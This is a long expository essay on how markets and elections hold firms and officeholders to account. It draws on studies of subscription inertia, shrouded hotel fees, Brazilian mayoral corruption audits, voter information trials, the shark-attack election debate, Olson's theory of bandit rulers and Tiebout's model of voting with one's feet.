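Perhaps people sensibly ignore a forgotten subscription because it may cost only a few dollars a month. Electricity costs more, and it is the same whichever company sells it. Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017), in *Power to Choose?*, studied what Texas households did after the state opened the electricity market to new sellers in 2002.

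Most customers stayed with their old supplier. It charged more than several of the newcomers but remained the largest seller for the first four years of competition. Switching took about 15 minutes, according to the American Economic Association, and Hortaçsu estimates that it saved around 8 per cent of the bill. A household paying $100 a month would save $96 a year, which is equivalent to $384 per hour spent switching.

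Hortaçsu and his co-authors found that these households rarely looked at other suppliers, and that those who did tended to favour the old company's name. That preference may have been reasonable for people who worried that an unknown company would handle their account badly, but it can't explain why so many never looked. Downs's reasoning suggests that people study every choice that is worth their time. If they did, most of these households would have switched, since each could do so without persuading its neighbours and would have kept the whole saving. The researchers also estimated that cheap ways of informing households would make them noticeably better off.

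This weakens the claim that buyers choose carefully because they bear the consequences of choosing badly. They have a stronger reason than voters to pay attention, but they often don't, even when the arithmetic is simple and their own money is at stake.

### Why rivals may not expose a hidden charge

Besides waiting for customers to forget, firms can advertise a low price and add fees later, or let people sign up online but make them phone to cancel. Einav and colleagues cite research that found many newspapers make cancelling harder than necessary, and experiments in which misleading screen designs led people to sign up for subscriptions they would otherwise have avoided.

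Defenders of markets reply that an honest competitor can tell the public about a rival's hidden fee and win its customers. In a 2006 article on "shrouded" prices, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed that exposing the fee may not be profitable, even when competition is fierce.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and hotels add a $30 charge for parking, which costs them nothing. Half the guests don't know about the charge in advance and end up paying it, while the other half know and park elsewhere, at a cost of $10 in money and trouble. Hotels earn an average of $15 a guest from parking, and competition forces them to cut the advertised room price by that amount, to $85. Now suppose a new hotel opens, charges $100 with free parking, and tells everyone about its rivals' hidden charge.

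| | Cost at a hotel with the hidden charge | Cost at the honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Guest who doesn't know about the charge | Expects $85, pays $115 | $100 |
| Guest who knows about the charge | $85 plus $10 to park elsewhere, or $95 | $100 |

Guests who don't hear the honest hotel's message about parking charges go to a rival because its room looks $15 cheaper. Those who do hear it also choose the rival but park elsewhere, which brings their total to $95 instead of the honest hotel's $100. The honest hotel has therefore paid to educate guests who stay with its competitors. Guests who know about the parking charge have no reason to object to it, since the people who pay it are subsidising their rooms.

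The hidden charge survives in this model if

s × F > e

where s is the share of customers who don't know about the charge, F is its size and e is what it costs an informed customer to avoid it. Here s × F is $15 and e is $10. If parking elsewhere cost $20, informed guests would pay $105 at the rival and choose the honest hotel instead, so exposing the charge would pay.

Gabaix and Laibson's argument therefore applies well to charges that a careful customer can easily avoid, such as a penalty for paying late or the renewal of a forgotten subscription. It applies poorly to a compulsory fee, because guests who learned of the fee would still have to pay $115 at the rival, so they would leave it. The model also leaves out anybody who could profit from exposing a charge without selling a competing product. For example, Einav and colleagues note that some companies now sell, by subscription, a service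 that finds and cancels people's unwanted subscriptions.

In the hotel example, competition leaves no hotel with an excess profit, and the average guest pays exactly what the room costs. But guests who don't know about the charge spend $20 more on a room and parking than those who do, and no competitor has a reason to help them. Checking for excess profit therefore isn't enough to tell whether a market treats people well. Well-informed hotel guests benefit from the others' ignorance, whereas in the Dominican shops, the customers who moved helped to lower prices for those who stayed.

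### Customers with few alternatives

Some customers know what is wrong but have nowhere better to go. The American Economic Association's 2016 article reported that hospital services in the United States, such as knee replacements and scans, cost 15 per cent more on average in places with a single hospital than in places with at least four. This figure comes from private insurance, where hospitals can raise their prices, which the English hospitals cannot do.

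Estimates for the whole economy are more contentious. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that listed American firms charged 21 per cent more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980, and 61 per cent more in 2016. By CORE Econ's formula, a firm with the 1980 markup would lose 5.8 per cent of its sales if it raised its price by one per cent, while a firm with the 2016 markup would lose 2.6 per cent. That would mean customers were less than half as likely to leave over a price rise in 2016 as in 1980.

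The economist James Traina objected that most of the increase disappears if one counts spending on marketing and management as a cost of production. A high markup may also pay for research or software that is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy. The 61 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that firms in general neglect their customers. The hospital comparison is narrower, but it is better evidence of what happens to people who have only one place to go.

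### The law on cancelling

Customers who want to leave may need a law that requires the company to let them cancel. In the United States, the federal rule on this subject dates from 1973. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) explains that the rule applies to product-of-the-month plans, in which a seller ships goods and charges for them unless the customer refuses them in time. It does not cover most modern subscriptions.

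In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, completed a much broader "click-to-cancel" rule. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) lists its main requirements as clear terms, the customer's express consent and a simple way to cancel. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down just before it would have taken effect, according to Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices*. The court ruled on procedural grounds in July 2025. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* reports that the FTC was found to have skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires.

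The FTC formally restored the old rule in February 2026. On 11 March it restarted the rulemaking by asking for public comments, due by 13 April (Gibson Dunn, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, 2026). The law firm BCLP expects the process to take years (*I'm Not Dead Yet*).

In the meantime, the FTC can still sue companies under an existing law on online sales, and BCLP notes that it has challenged the subscription practices of both Amazon and Uber. Jones Day counts roughly 30 states that have also taken action. New York City adopted a rule, effective 1 October 2026, that requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). It is the first city rule of its kind, according to *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (Bhat, 2026).

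Easy cancellation helps only people who have decided to leave. Einav and colleagues suspect that forgetfulness matters more than the trouble of cancelling, although they can't confirm this with their data. They estimate that making subscribers choose again every six months would remove 45 to 48 per cent of the extra revenue that sellers get from inertia, if prices and sign-ups stayed the same. It would also burden satisfied subscribers, who would have to keep renewing.

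How much customers depend on government varies widely between markets. A shopper buying rice needs little from the law beyond honest weights and a ban on fraud. The Dominican grocers outside the card scheme had opened freely and competed with one another, and the government's own limit on affiliated shops gave some grocers power over poor families. In English hospitals, by contrast, officials had to give patients a choice of hospital, publish the waiting times and set the prices, and they may have made care worse by setting some prices too low.

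Subscriptions fall in between. Anyone can start a rival streaming service without permission, but the rival can't make another company's cancellation page easier to use, and may have a difficult one itself. Companies that profit when customers forget or put off leaving can also afford to fight rules that make cancelling easier, as they did in the court case. Customers who can't easily leave a company therefore rely partly on officeholders, who have more reason to help if voters notice when they don't.

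## Whether voters notice poor government and punish it

An election can discipline a mayor only if voters notice poor results, blame the mayor for them and vote accordingly. The mayor also has to want another term and fear losing it. Political scientists call it retrospective voting when voters reward or punish officeholders for how things went during their term.

Suppose a mayor won the last election by 54,000 votes to 46,000 and has since let rubbish pile up. If 40 per cent of the mayor's supporters notice, and half of those blame the mayor rather than the contractor or the weather, 10,800 people have a reason to vote for the rival. If a third of them switch to the rival, the mayor still wins by 50,400 to 49,600. If 40 per cent of them switch, which is only 720 more people, the mayor loses by 50,320 to 49,680.

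### Brazilian mayors who can and cannot run again

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so first-term mayors usually have an election to worry about and second-term mayors mostly don't. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan compared how much public money the two groups misused.

Their figures come from an anti-corruption programme that began in 2003, when the federal government started choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each one. The auditors spent about a week checking accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents. They found a lot of corruption. In Itapetinga, for example, officials advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

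Ferraz and Finan counted money as corruptly spent if it involved a rigged contract, theft or an inflated bill. Across 476 municipalities, this was 5.5 per cent of the audited funds under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors, a difference they put at 27 per cent. After they allowed for other differences between the mayors and the towns, the gap grew to 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 in a municipality that received the average $2 million in federal money.

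Although the audited towns were chosen by lottery, mayors were not randomly assigned to second terms. Second-term mayors might have stolen more for reasons unrelated to elections, so Ferraz and Finan made several narrower comparisons.

| Other possible explanation | Comparison | Extra corruption under second-term mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that re-elect mayors tolerate more corruption | Towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won in 2000, and towns where the mayor narrowly lost | 2.8 to 4.7 points |
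| Mayors who win twice are abler, at stealing as well as campaigning | Second-term mayors, and first-term mayors who went on to win again | 4.0 points |
| Second-term mayors have had time to learn how to steal | Second-term mayors, and first-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 points |
| The same | Second-term mayors, and first-term mayors who had been mayors or local legislators | 2.7 points |

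The gap remains in every row, although the smallest estimate in the first row and the estimate in the last row are too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. Comparing very close elections is useful because luck largely decides them, so towns where the race narrowly went one way should be much like towns where it narrowly went the other.

Ferraz and Finan also looked at violations that residents were unlikely to notice or care about, such as badly stored medicine or health money spent on teachers' salaries. They found no clear difference in these between first-term and second-term mayors. If second-term mayors had simply learned to break rules, they would presumably have committed more of these violations too, so the result points towards elections as the cause. It also means that the threat of losing office protected residents mainly from violations they could see. Competition between English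 hospitals in the 1990s had likewise improved mainly the parts of the service that people could see.

Elections reduced the theft of public money in Brazil, but most of it continued. The average first-term mayor, who could run again, presided over about three-quarters as much corruption as a second-term mayor, who could not. Elections restrained mayors less when they had little to fear. In towns where the mayor's party held about 55 per cent of the council, first-term mayors were as corrupt as second-term ones.

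### What makes effort worthwhile

The political scientist Scott Ashworth reviewed research on these questions in *Electoral Accountability* (2012). In his account, politicians respond more to voters when office is more rewarding and when voters have more precise information about their performance. Both points follow from the formula for whether an opportunistic politician works or shirks.

Suppose a mayor values another term at 100 and avoiding effort at 20. If voters have only a vague idea of how the city is doing, effort might raise the chance of re-election from 45 to 55 per cent. That gain is worth 10 to the mayor, which is too little to justify the effort. If voters can judge performance well, effort might raise the chance from 30 to 70 per cent, a gain worth 40, so the mayor would work. Tripling the value of office to 300 would also make the mayor work, even with poorly informed voters,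 because a ten-point improvement would then be worth 30.

However, the subject of the information matters. Ferraz and Finan found that second-term mayors were nearly 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors in towns with no local newspaper or AM radio station, but only 1.4 points more corrupt in towns that had one. This looks backwards, since a local radio station ought to give first-term mayors, who can seek re-election, more reason to behave, and so widen the gap.

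Their explanation is that journalists may find out what sort of person the mayor is, whatever the mayor does. A corrupt mayor who expects to be exposed before the election gains nothing by not stealing during the first term. Voters then remove the corrupt mayors, so those who reach a second term are more honest. The figures fit this account, since corruption in towns with local media was about five points lower among second-term mayors and about three points higher among first-term mayors. But only about one town in six had no local media, so the comparison depends on a fairly small group of places. Kartik and colleagues' model has a similar tension between deterrence and replacement.

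### When an audit becomes public

Officials published the audits and sent summaries to the media. Because of the lottery, some towns' audits came out before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others came out afterwards. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used this random timing to test whether voters punish corruption when they hear about it. They compared 373 first-term mayors, all eligible to run again.

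On average, mayors whose audits were published before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines mayors with good and bad audit results. Among mayors whose audits were published in time, about 53 per cent of those with no corrupt violations won re-election, compared with about 20 per cent of those with three. Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate is that publication reduced the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points for a mayor with two violations and by almost 14 for a mayor with three.

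That estimate leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations. Including them makes the effect smaller and not statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive.

Whether an audit mattered seems to have depended on local radio. When an audit found three violations, publishing it lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 16 percentage points in a town with one AM station and about 4 points in a town with none. An audit that found no corruption raised the mayor's chance by 17 points in towns with a station. Voters had apparently assumed that any mayor was somewhat corrupt, and they rewarded those who turned out not to be.

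Rival candidates also spread the news. In Viçosa, a small town where auditors had found a great deal of corruption, the challenger publicised the report with pamphlets and a large screen in the centre of town. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

Mayors whose audits came out after the election had about a 40 per cent chance of winning, almost regardless of what the auditors later found. Without an audit, voters apparently couldn't tell the more corrupt mayors from the less corrupt. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that first-term mayors stole less because they feared voters, since they should have had little to fear from voters who couldn't detect corruption. Mayors may have avoided thefts that residents would notice, such as those that left a school without lunches. A simple count of violations doesn't distinguish these from other thefts. Mayors may also have overestimated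 how likely they were to get caught.

### Leaflets, text messages and videos

Charities and aid donors have spent heavily on informing voters about their politicians, hoping this will help them choose better. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest coordinated test of this idea, a project called Metaketa I. Seven teams designed randomised trials for six countries. Before collecting any results, they agreed on common measurements and published their plan for pooling the data, so that nobody could pick out the favourable findings later. The trial in India was not completed. Of the other six, two took place in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

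In most of the trials, researchers first asked people what they believed about their politician. In Benin, for example, they asked whether voters thought their representative took part in the National Assembly more or less than other members did. Within two months of the election, they gave a random selection of voters the facts by leaflet, text message or video. An average record was good news to voters who had expected worse and bad news to those who had expected better. After the election, the researchers surveyed people about how they had voted.

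The pooled sample contained about 24,000 observations. Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.62 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19). Bad news, which should have reduced support, raised it by 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither result is distinguishable from zero. The researchers repeated the analysis with all 18,886 combinations of the reasonable choices they might have made, and fewer than one in a hundred showed a significant effect on how people voted.

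The voters' beliefs about their politicians' performance had almost no relationship to the actual record (a correlation of about 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match), so the leaflets often told people something new. On average, though, people who received them didn't change their opinion of the politician's honesty or effort, and in some places many hadn't understood the message. According to Downs's theory of rational ignorance, people won't go to the trouble of getting political information, but these voters seem to have made little use of it even when somebody brought it to their door.

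The trial results count against the idea that missing facts are the main thing preventing voters from controlling politicians. They are much weaker evidence about whether elections work. Everyone in the trials, with or without a leaflet, was voting in an election, so the comparison can't show how politicians would behave without elections. Voters who received no leaflet could still judge politicians by the state of the roads or the clinic. A politician may also have worked harder for years because an election was coming, and that effect would be the same in both groups.

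The information also reached people differently than it would in a real scandal. Dunning and colleagues tested information given to people privately, whereas the Brazilian audits reached whole towns through radio and rival campaigns. People who hear news this way know that their neighbours have heard it too, and may find it easier to act on. Three of the teams also gave the information in public. Good news then had a large effect, though most of that effect came from a single study, and bad news still had no effect.

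The pooled trials may also have missed a small effect. They had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about five votes in a hundred, but a loss of two in a hundred would defeat a mayor who was heading for 51 per cent.

*Linkages of Electoral Accountability*, a review of work on the economy, corruption and ideology, finds that studies from the last two decades increasingly report results that are negative or hold only under certain conditions. It argues that positive findings look weaker when researchers examine the links between conduct, votes and later policy separately.

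### Sharks and other bad luck

Voters who do punish officeholders may punish them for the wrong things. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in 12 days along the New Jersey coast and caused a panic, according to Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016). Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, wondered whether the attacks had hurt President Woodrow Wilson's bid for re-election that November.

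Achen and Bartels concluded in *Blind Retrospection* that voters in beach communities punished Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks by voting against him in 1916. Spalding (2026), in *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?*, reports their estimate that he lost about ten points there. Achen and Bartels also concluded that voters regularly punish governments for droughts and floods. They think this happens whenever people can find a way to hold the government responsible for the disaster or, more often, for relieving it. If voters behave like this, elections may remove good and bad governments alike, as a coin toss would.

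Fowler and Hall tested the claim in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016), using every fatal shark attack in American history and county results from every presidential election between 1872 and 2012. They found no systematic effect. The New Jersey result also became smaller and weaker when they analysed the counties in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels had a separate result for beach towns in Ocean County. According to the summary in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), that result shrank once Fowler and Hall corrected for changes in town boundaries, and the other beach counties showed nothing similar.

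Fowler and Hall then applied the original method to elections without shark attacks, and it still found an effect quite often. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports that Achen and Bartels had put the probability of seeing such a large result by chance at about one in a hundred, while Fowler and Hall put it at about one in three.

Achen and Bartels replied that the count of attacks since 1872 had no real bearing on their work, because they had never claimed that shark attacks generally influence presidential elections. That is a fair answer to the national figures, since most attacks probably caused far less panic than those of 1916, but it doesn't answer the tests on New Jersey, which are the stronger part of the criticism. The debate continues, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) re-examines the case through the damage the attacks did to tourism. For now, the 1916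 attacks are weak evidence that voters are irrational.

Evidence that voters punish governments for droughts and floods is harder to dismiss, but these events are also less clearly irrelevant to how well a government has performed. Residents can reasonably blame a mayor for leaving the drains blocked, though not for heavy rain, and they may not find out about the drains until there is a flood. To show that voters are behaving foolishly, researchers would have to separate anger about the flood itself from anger about the drains.

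Some blind punishment would weaken elections without making them useless. In the example above, well-informed voters keep a diligent mayor 70 per cent of the time and a neglectful one 30 per cent. Suppose events outside anyone's control settle a quarter of elections, half of them in the mayor's favour. The diligent mayor's chance falls to 65 per cent and the neglectful mayor's rises to 35 per cent. The benefit of effort to the mayor falls from 40 to 30, which is still more than its burden of 20.

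Customers, like voters, punish bad luck. A seaside hotel loses bookings after a shark attack, however well its owner runs it. Anyone who criticizes democracy because voters blame incumbents for shark attacks should therefore check, as Wittman would insist, whether markets do any better.

### Knowing whom to blame

A phone customer whose calls keep dropping can leave without knowing whether the engineers or the accountants are responsible, and the company has to work out what went wrong. A resident with rubbish on his street has a harder job, because the fault might lie with the mayor, the refuse department, the contractor or a national government that cut the city's budget, and his vote removes only one of them.

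In *Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability*, Slough models a voter, a politician and a bureaucrat. How much the voter can learn about the politician from public services depends on whether the bureaucrat follows instructions. If refuse crews ignore all instructions, for example, the streets will be equally dirty under a hard-working mayor and a lazy one, so residents learn nothing about the mayor from the state of the streets. If the crews do as they are told, dirty streets are good evidence against the mayor. Slough argues that this may explain why making results more visible only sometimes improves accountability.

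Democratic Audit's *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected* (2014) describes a cross-country comparison that found little sign that unemployment falls after voters remove a government. In Britain, Labour lost ninety seats and left office in 2010, yet unemployment stayed at or above its 2010 level for three of the next four years, then fell by about a fifth in a single year.

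This counts against the idea that elections improve government by finding better people to run the economy. It is weaker evidence against the idea that elections deter governments from performing badly. If every government fears defeat and tries equally hard, a new one will do no better than the old one, even though both would have done worse without elections. Governments also have limited control over unemployment, which depends partly on what happens in other countries.

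### Why most incumbents win

In most recent elections to the US House of Representatives, more than nine in ten members who ran again won. Several quite different situations could produce this figure, although people often take it as proof that voters don't hold politicians to account.

Members may win because they serve voters well. If fear of defeat makes them all work hard, few may lose, and an observer who counted only defeats might wrongly conclude that the threat had no effect. Similarly, a shop that never loses a customer may be very good, or it may have no competitors.

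Members may also win because no strong challenger runs against them. An ambitious state legislator may prefer to wait until the sitting member retires, since a campaign against a well-known incumbent is expensive and likely to fail. Some members who expect to lose retire instead of running, and re-election rates exclude them.

A member may also survive because the district is safe. Suppose that in 90 of 100 districts the leading party is ahead by more than 20 points, and in the other ten by less than 10. If five in every hundred voters angrily switch from the governing party to the opposition, its margin over the opposition falls by 10 points in every district. At least 90 of the 100 members still keep their seats, even though voters reacted equally strongly everywhere. In a safe district, the dominant party's own supporters could still replace the member in a primary, the vote that chooses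 the party's candidate, but many of them may not follow the member's work closely enough to want to.

Even a few defeats can change who governs. In 2010 about 85 per cent of the House members who ran again won, but Republicans gained 63 seats and took control of the chamber from the Democrats. Voters had punished a party while leaving most of its members in place. According to *Elections and accountability for the economy*, some scholars insist that voters hold officeholders to account only if they remove those who perform badly, while most are satisfied if those officeholders lose votes. If a neglectful member falls from 70 per cent of the vote to 60, voters have held that member to account only by the looser standard, and the member may not feel much pressure to improve.

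A low re-election rate is also hard to interpret. Only about 40 per cent of Brazilian mayors had won a second term since the rules first allowed it, and Ferraz and Finan note that incumbents in India have little advantage or even a disadvantage. Brazilian mayors therefore had far more reason than members of the US House to worry about losing. But voters who hadn't seen an audit removed the less corrupt mayors about as often as the more corrupt ones, so most of that turnover was unrelated to how much the mayors had stolen.

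## Whether an organisation can survive while neglecting the people it serves

Voters can remove a bad mayor, but the city government stays in place and goes on collecting taxes. In the earlier example, a regional phone company that lost 60 per cent of its customers ran out of money in the third month. If 60 per cent of a city's households were just as unhappy with their rubbish collection, the city would lose no revenue, because a household that stops paying property tax faces penalties and may eventually lose its home.

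Some critics of government argue that a state, unlike a firm, can survive neglecting the people it serves. A firm depends on payments from customers, who stop paying if they are neglected, and it has to close if its revenue stays below its costs. A state can collect taxes by force, so neglected citizens have to keep paying. On this view, people who run an organisation that can't fail have little reason to improve it.

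### Rulers who do not need consent

The argument works best against dictatorships. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) explains how a ruler can last on forced payments alone. His example is the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed part of China heavily in the 1920s but whom people there apparently still preferred to the roving bandits he suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything, since another bandit will steal whatever he leaves, and people soon stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year. He leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, and he provides order because it increases what he can tax. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

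A settled bandit serves his subjects only as far as he profits from it. If he takes a third of national income in tax, he gets back a third of anything he adds to it. A flood wall that costs $1 million and saves his subjects $2 million would bring him only about $667,000 in tax, so he doesn't build it.

Olson argued that people cannot be expected to overthrow a ruler just because they would be better off without him. Each rebel takes the full risk but receives a tiny share of the benefit, so most people wait for others to act. Determined autocrats from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein survived while making their people suffer terribly. Olson argued that when such rulers fall, it is usually for another reason, such as a dispute over the succession, and another autocrat often takes over.

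Even a bandit needs soldiers and tax collectors. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues argue that every leader depends on a coalition of supporters, and that the coalition's size largely determines how the leader treats everybody else. A ruler with $1 billion to spend who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. A leader with the same budget who needs five million voters could give each only $200, and would probably do better to spend the money on roads and schools that they can all use.

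Members of a small coalition also have more to lose by changing sides. If the ruler picks those 1,000 people from 100,000 who are eligible, and a rival would pick at random, a member who helps the rival has a one in a hundred chance of a place in the new coalition. This theory explains how a ruler can neglect nearly everyone and remain secure, but critics have challenged its statistical tests, partly because countries where leaders need large coalitions differ from dictatorships in many other ways.

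Fear of losing power can make an autocrat behave worse. Suppose a farm is worth $10,000 and yields $500 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last more than 20 years gains more by taxing the farm, and one who expects to last less time gains more by seizing it. A dictator who expects a coup whatever he does therefore has a reason to take what he can, while elected mayors who fear defeat have a reason to work harder, because voters may then keep them in office.

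### What compulsory taxes prove about democracies

The argument that compulsory taxes let a government survive while neglecting the people it serves leaves out elections. Taxes protect a dictator as well as the state, but in a democracy voters can remove officeholders even though the state keeps collecting taxes. A defeated mayor can't use next year's taxes to stay in office.

A state's ability to survive bad officeholders is partly a benefit to the people they neglect. When a phone company closes, its rivals can take over its customers and masts, but when a state collapses, its citizens may be left with roving bandits. Many residents who despise their mayor would also be horrified if the city government disappeared.

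The argument does show, more narrowly, that democracies must rely on votes and complaints to warn or punish officeholders who neglect people, because a fall in revenue won't. This reliance is a serious weakness in offices that voters rarely think about. The staff of a licensing office, for example, keep their jobs and budget however long the queue gets, unless a politician intervenes.

Voters can sometimes reduce a government's revenue themselves. In 1978 Californians passed Proposition 13, which capped property tax at one per cent of a property's assessed value and cut local governments' property tax revenue by more than half. But the cut affected well-run towns as well as badly run ones, whereas customers who leave a phone company reduce only that company's revenue.

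Olson also found a difference between democracies and dictatorships that doesn't depend on democratic leaders being kinder. Suppose national income would be 100 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces it by one because people work and invest less. An autocrat and an elected majority would each keep all the tax, but the majority's members also earn a third of the country's market income.

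| Tax rate | National income | Tax collected, all of which an autocrat keeps | Majority's income from tax and work | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 4.2 |

The autocrat gains most from a tax rate of 50 per cent, and the majority from a rate of 25 per cent. The majority prefers a lower rate because its members also lose wages and profits when taxes shrink the economy. However, the outvoted citizens, whose position Buchanan described as coercion, still pay a quarter of their income and get nothing back. Olson's comparison is therefore a reason to expect less plunder under elections, but not fair treatment of everybody.

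### What closure and survival reveal about firms

Firms often close. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures have long shown that about a fifth of new American business establishments close within a year, about half within five years and about two-thirds within ten.

Many firms that close haven't neglected their customers. A popular café may close because the landlord doubles the rent or the owner retires. Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, found in 2003 that owners considered about a third of closed firms successful at closure. New firms are also much more likely to close than old ones, which have had time to acquire customers who don't look elsewhere. Closure figures therefore show that starting a business is risky, but they provide little evidence of how long an established company can get away with bad service.

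Survival doesn't prove that a company serves its customers well. Economists often measure a plant's productivity by its revenue because they don't know what it charged. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American industries for which they had separate data on prices and quantities, including bread and ready-mixed concrete. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, while those that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge higher ones.

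Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker each day and sells them at $1.50, while another makes 80 and sells them at $2. The second brings in $160 per worker and the first $150, so the less efficient bakery looks more productive. If their costs per worker are the same, it is also more profitable and more likely to survive a bad year. Its accounts would look the same whether customers pay $2 because they love the bread or because there is no other bakery within walking distance.

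Foster and colleagues concluded that efficiency and demand both help manufacturing plants to survive, and that earlier studies had understated both effects by combining them. Established plants also charged more than new ones, so measures based on revenue made newcomers look less efficient than they were. Markets select firms for profitability, which can come from good service or from having customers who can't leave.

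### How firms outlast the people they neglect

Some firms have a monopoly, such as water companies in England, where households can't choose their supplier. In May 2025 the industry regulator fined Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people, £122.7 million, mostly for failures in handling sewage. The company was close to financial collapse by then because of its debts, not a loss of customers.

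Governments also rescue firms. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of managers who expect somebody else to cover their losses, as the Nigerian railways' managers did. From late 2008 the US government put about $80 billion into the car industry, mainly General Motors and Chrysler, and got most of it back. General Motors' chief executive resigned at the government's request, and its shareholders lost nearly everything when it went through bankruptcy. The rescue kept the company going under a new chief executive, much as a city government continues when voters replace its mayor.

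Other firms use the law to keep rivals out. In 1937 New York City limited the number of taxi permits, known as medallions. By 2014 a medallion was selling for more than $1 million, largely because the limit protected its owner from competition. The price collapsed after app-based services such as Uber found a way round the limit, which had by then protected medallion owners for more than 70 years.

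Olson explains why firms lobby for such privileges even when the privileges cost everyone else far more than the firms gain. A group that earns one per cent of national income bears only about one per cent of the damage a law does to the economy. If the law gives the group $1 million, it comes out ahead unless the damage exceeds $100 million. Olson thought a typical American lobby represented less than one per cent of the country's earning capacity. Officeholders have to agree to these laws, so voters who don't hold officeholders to account may also lose some of their power as customers.

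The East India Company acquired the powers of a state. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765, after the company's private army had won a series of battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. After that, much of its income came from people who had never chosen to buy anything from it.

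A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people, by most estimates. Warren Hastings, the company's governor there, reported in 1772 that it had raised more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Many of the company's officials hoped to make a fortune within a few years and go home, so, like roving bandits, they had reason to take what they could.

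The East India Company's commercial customers had more power over it than the people it taxed. By 1772 it had large stocks of unsold tea and couldn't pay its debts, so Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year and began to supervise it more closely. It went on governing much of India until 1858, when the Crown took over after a rebellion. Bengal's taxpayers could no more withhold their money from the company than from a king. The argument about compulsory revenue therefore applies to any organisation that can force people to pay, which is usually a state but occasionally a company.

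### Choosing a government by moving

People can escape a government's taxes by moving out of its territory. In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout modelled towns that compete for residents. One town has excellent schools and high taxes, another has few services and low taxes, and each household moves to the one that suits it best. Tiebout argued that these choices reveal how much people want public services. Other economists had argued that no market could reveal this, since anyone can enjoy a park while pretending not to value it.

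In Tiebout's model, households know what every town offers and can move freely. They live on dividends, so they don't have to stay near a job. They also have many towns to choose from, and no town's services affect its neighbours.

Tiebout also treated each town's taxes and services as largely fixed. Households in his model sort themselves among towns, but this doesn't necessarily make any town better run. A council that wastes a tenth of its budget may keep doing so if its residents still prefer its mix of services to what other towns offer. Stigler made a stronger claim about accountability, that competing towns have to cut their taxes to the cost of their services.

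In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) found that people came closer to moving freely in the forests and savannahs of Brazil and central Africa. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had described how Nambikuara families in Brazil who were unhappy with their chief would join a band they thought better managed. Hirschman pointed out that people in such societies could usually live off unoccupied land, and that a large state rarely emerges where leaving is so easy. He added that these societies were later no match for more powerful ones that had states.

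Somin, the legal scholar who regards most political ignorance as rational, makes the modern case for foot voting, or choosing a government by moving to the place it governs. In an article for *The Week*, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that foot voting avoids both the tiny weight of a single vote and the ignorance it causes, because a family's choice of town decides where it lives.

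Somin's case is strongest where people have no meaningful vote. He writes in *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* (Cato Unbound) that about a third of the world's people live under authoritarian regimes, and that emigration is probably their only hope of making any political choice. He also cites estimates that free migration would roughly double world output. Most of that gain would come from people working where they can produce more, so the estimates don't measure how well the threat of emigration disciplines the governments they leave.

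### Why so few people leave

The expense of moving limits how well the option to leave protects residents from a neglectful council. Suppose moving would cost a household $20,000 in fees, time and disruption, and the household expects to stay in its new home for ten years. The council's neglect can cost the household up to $2,000 a year before moving becomes worthwhile. A phone customer who would spend $60 in time and fees to join a better network for two years will put up with a loss of only $30 a year.

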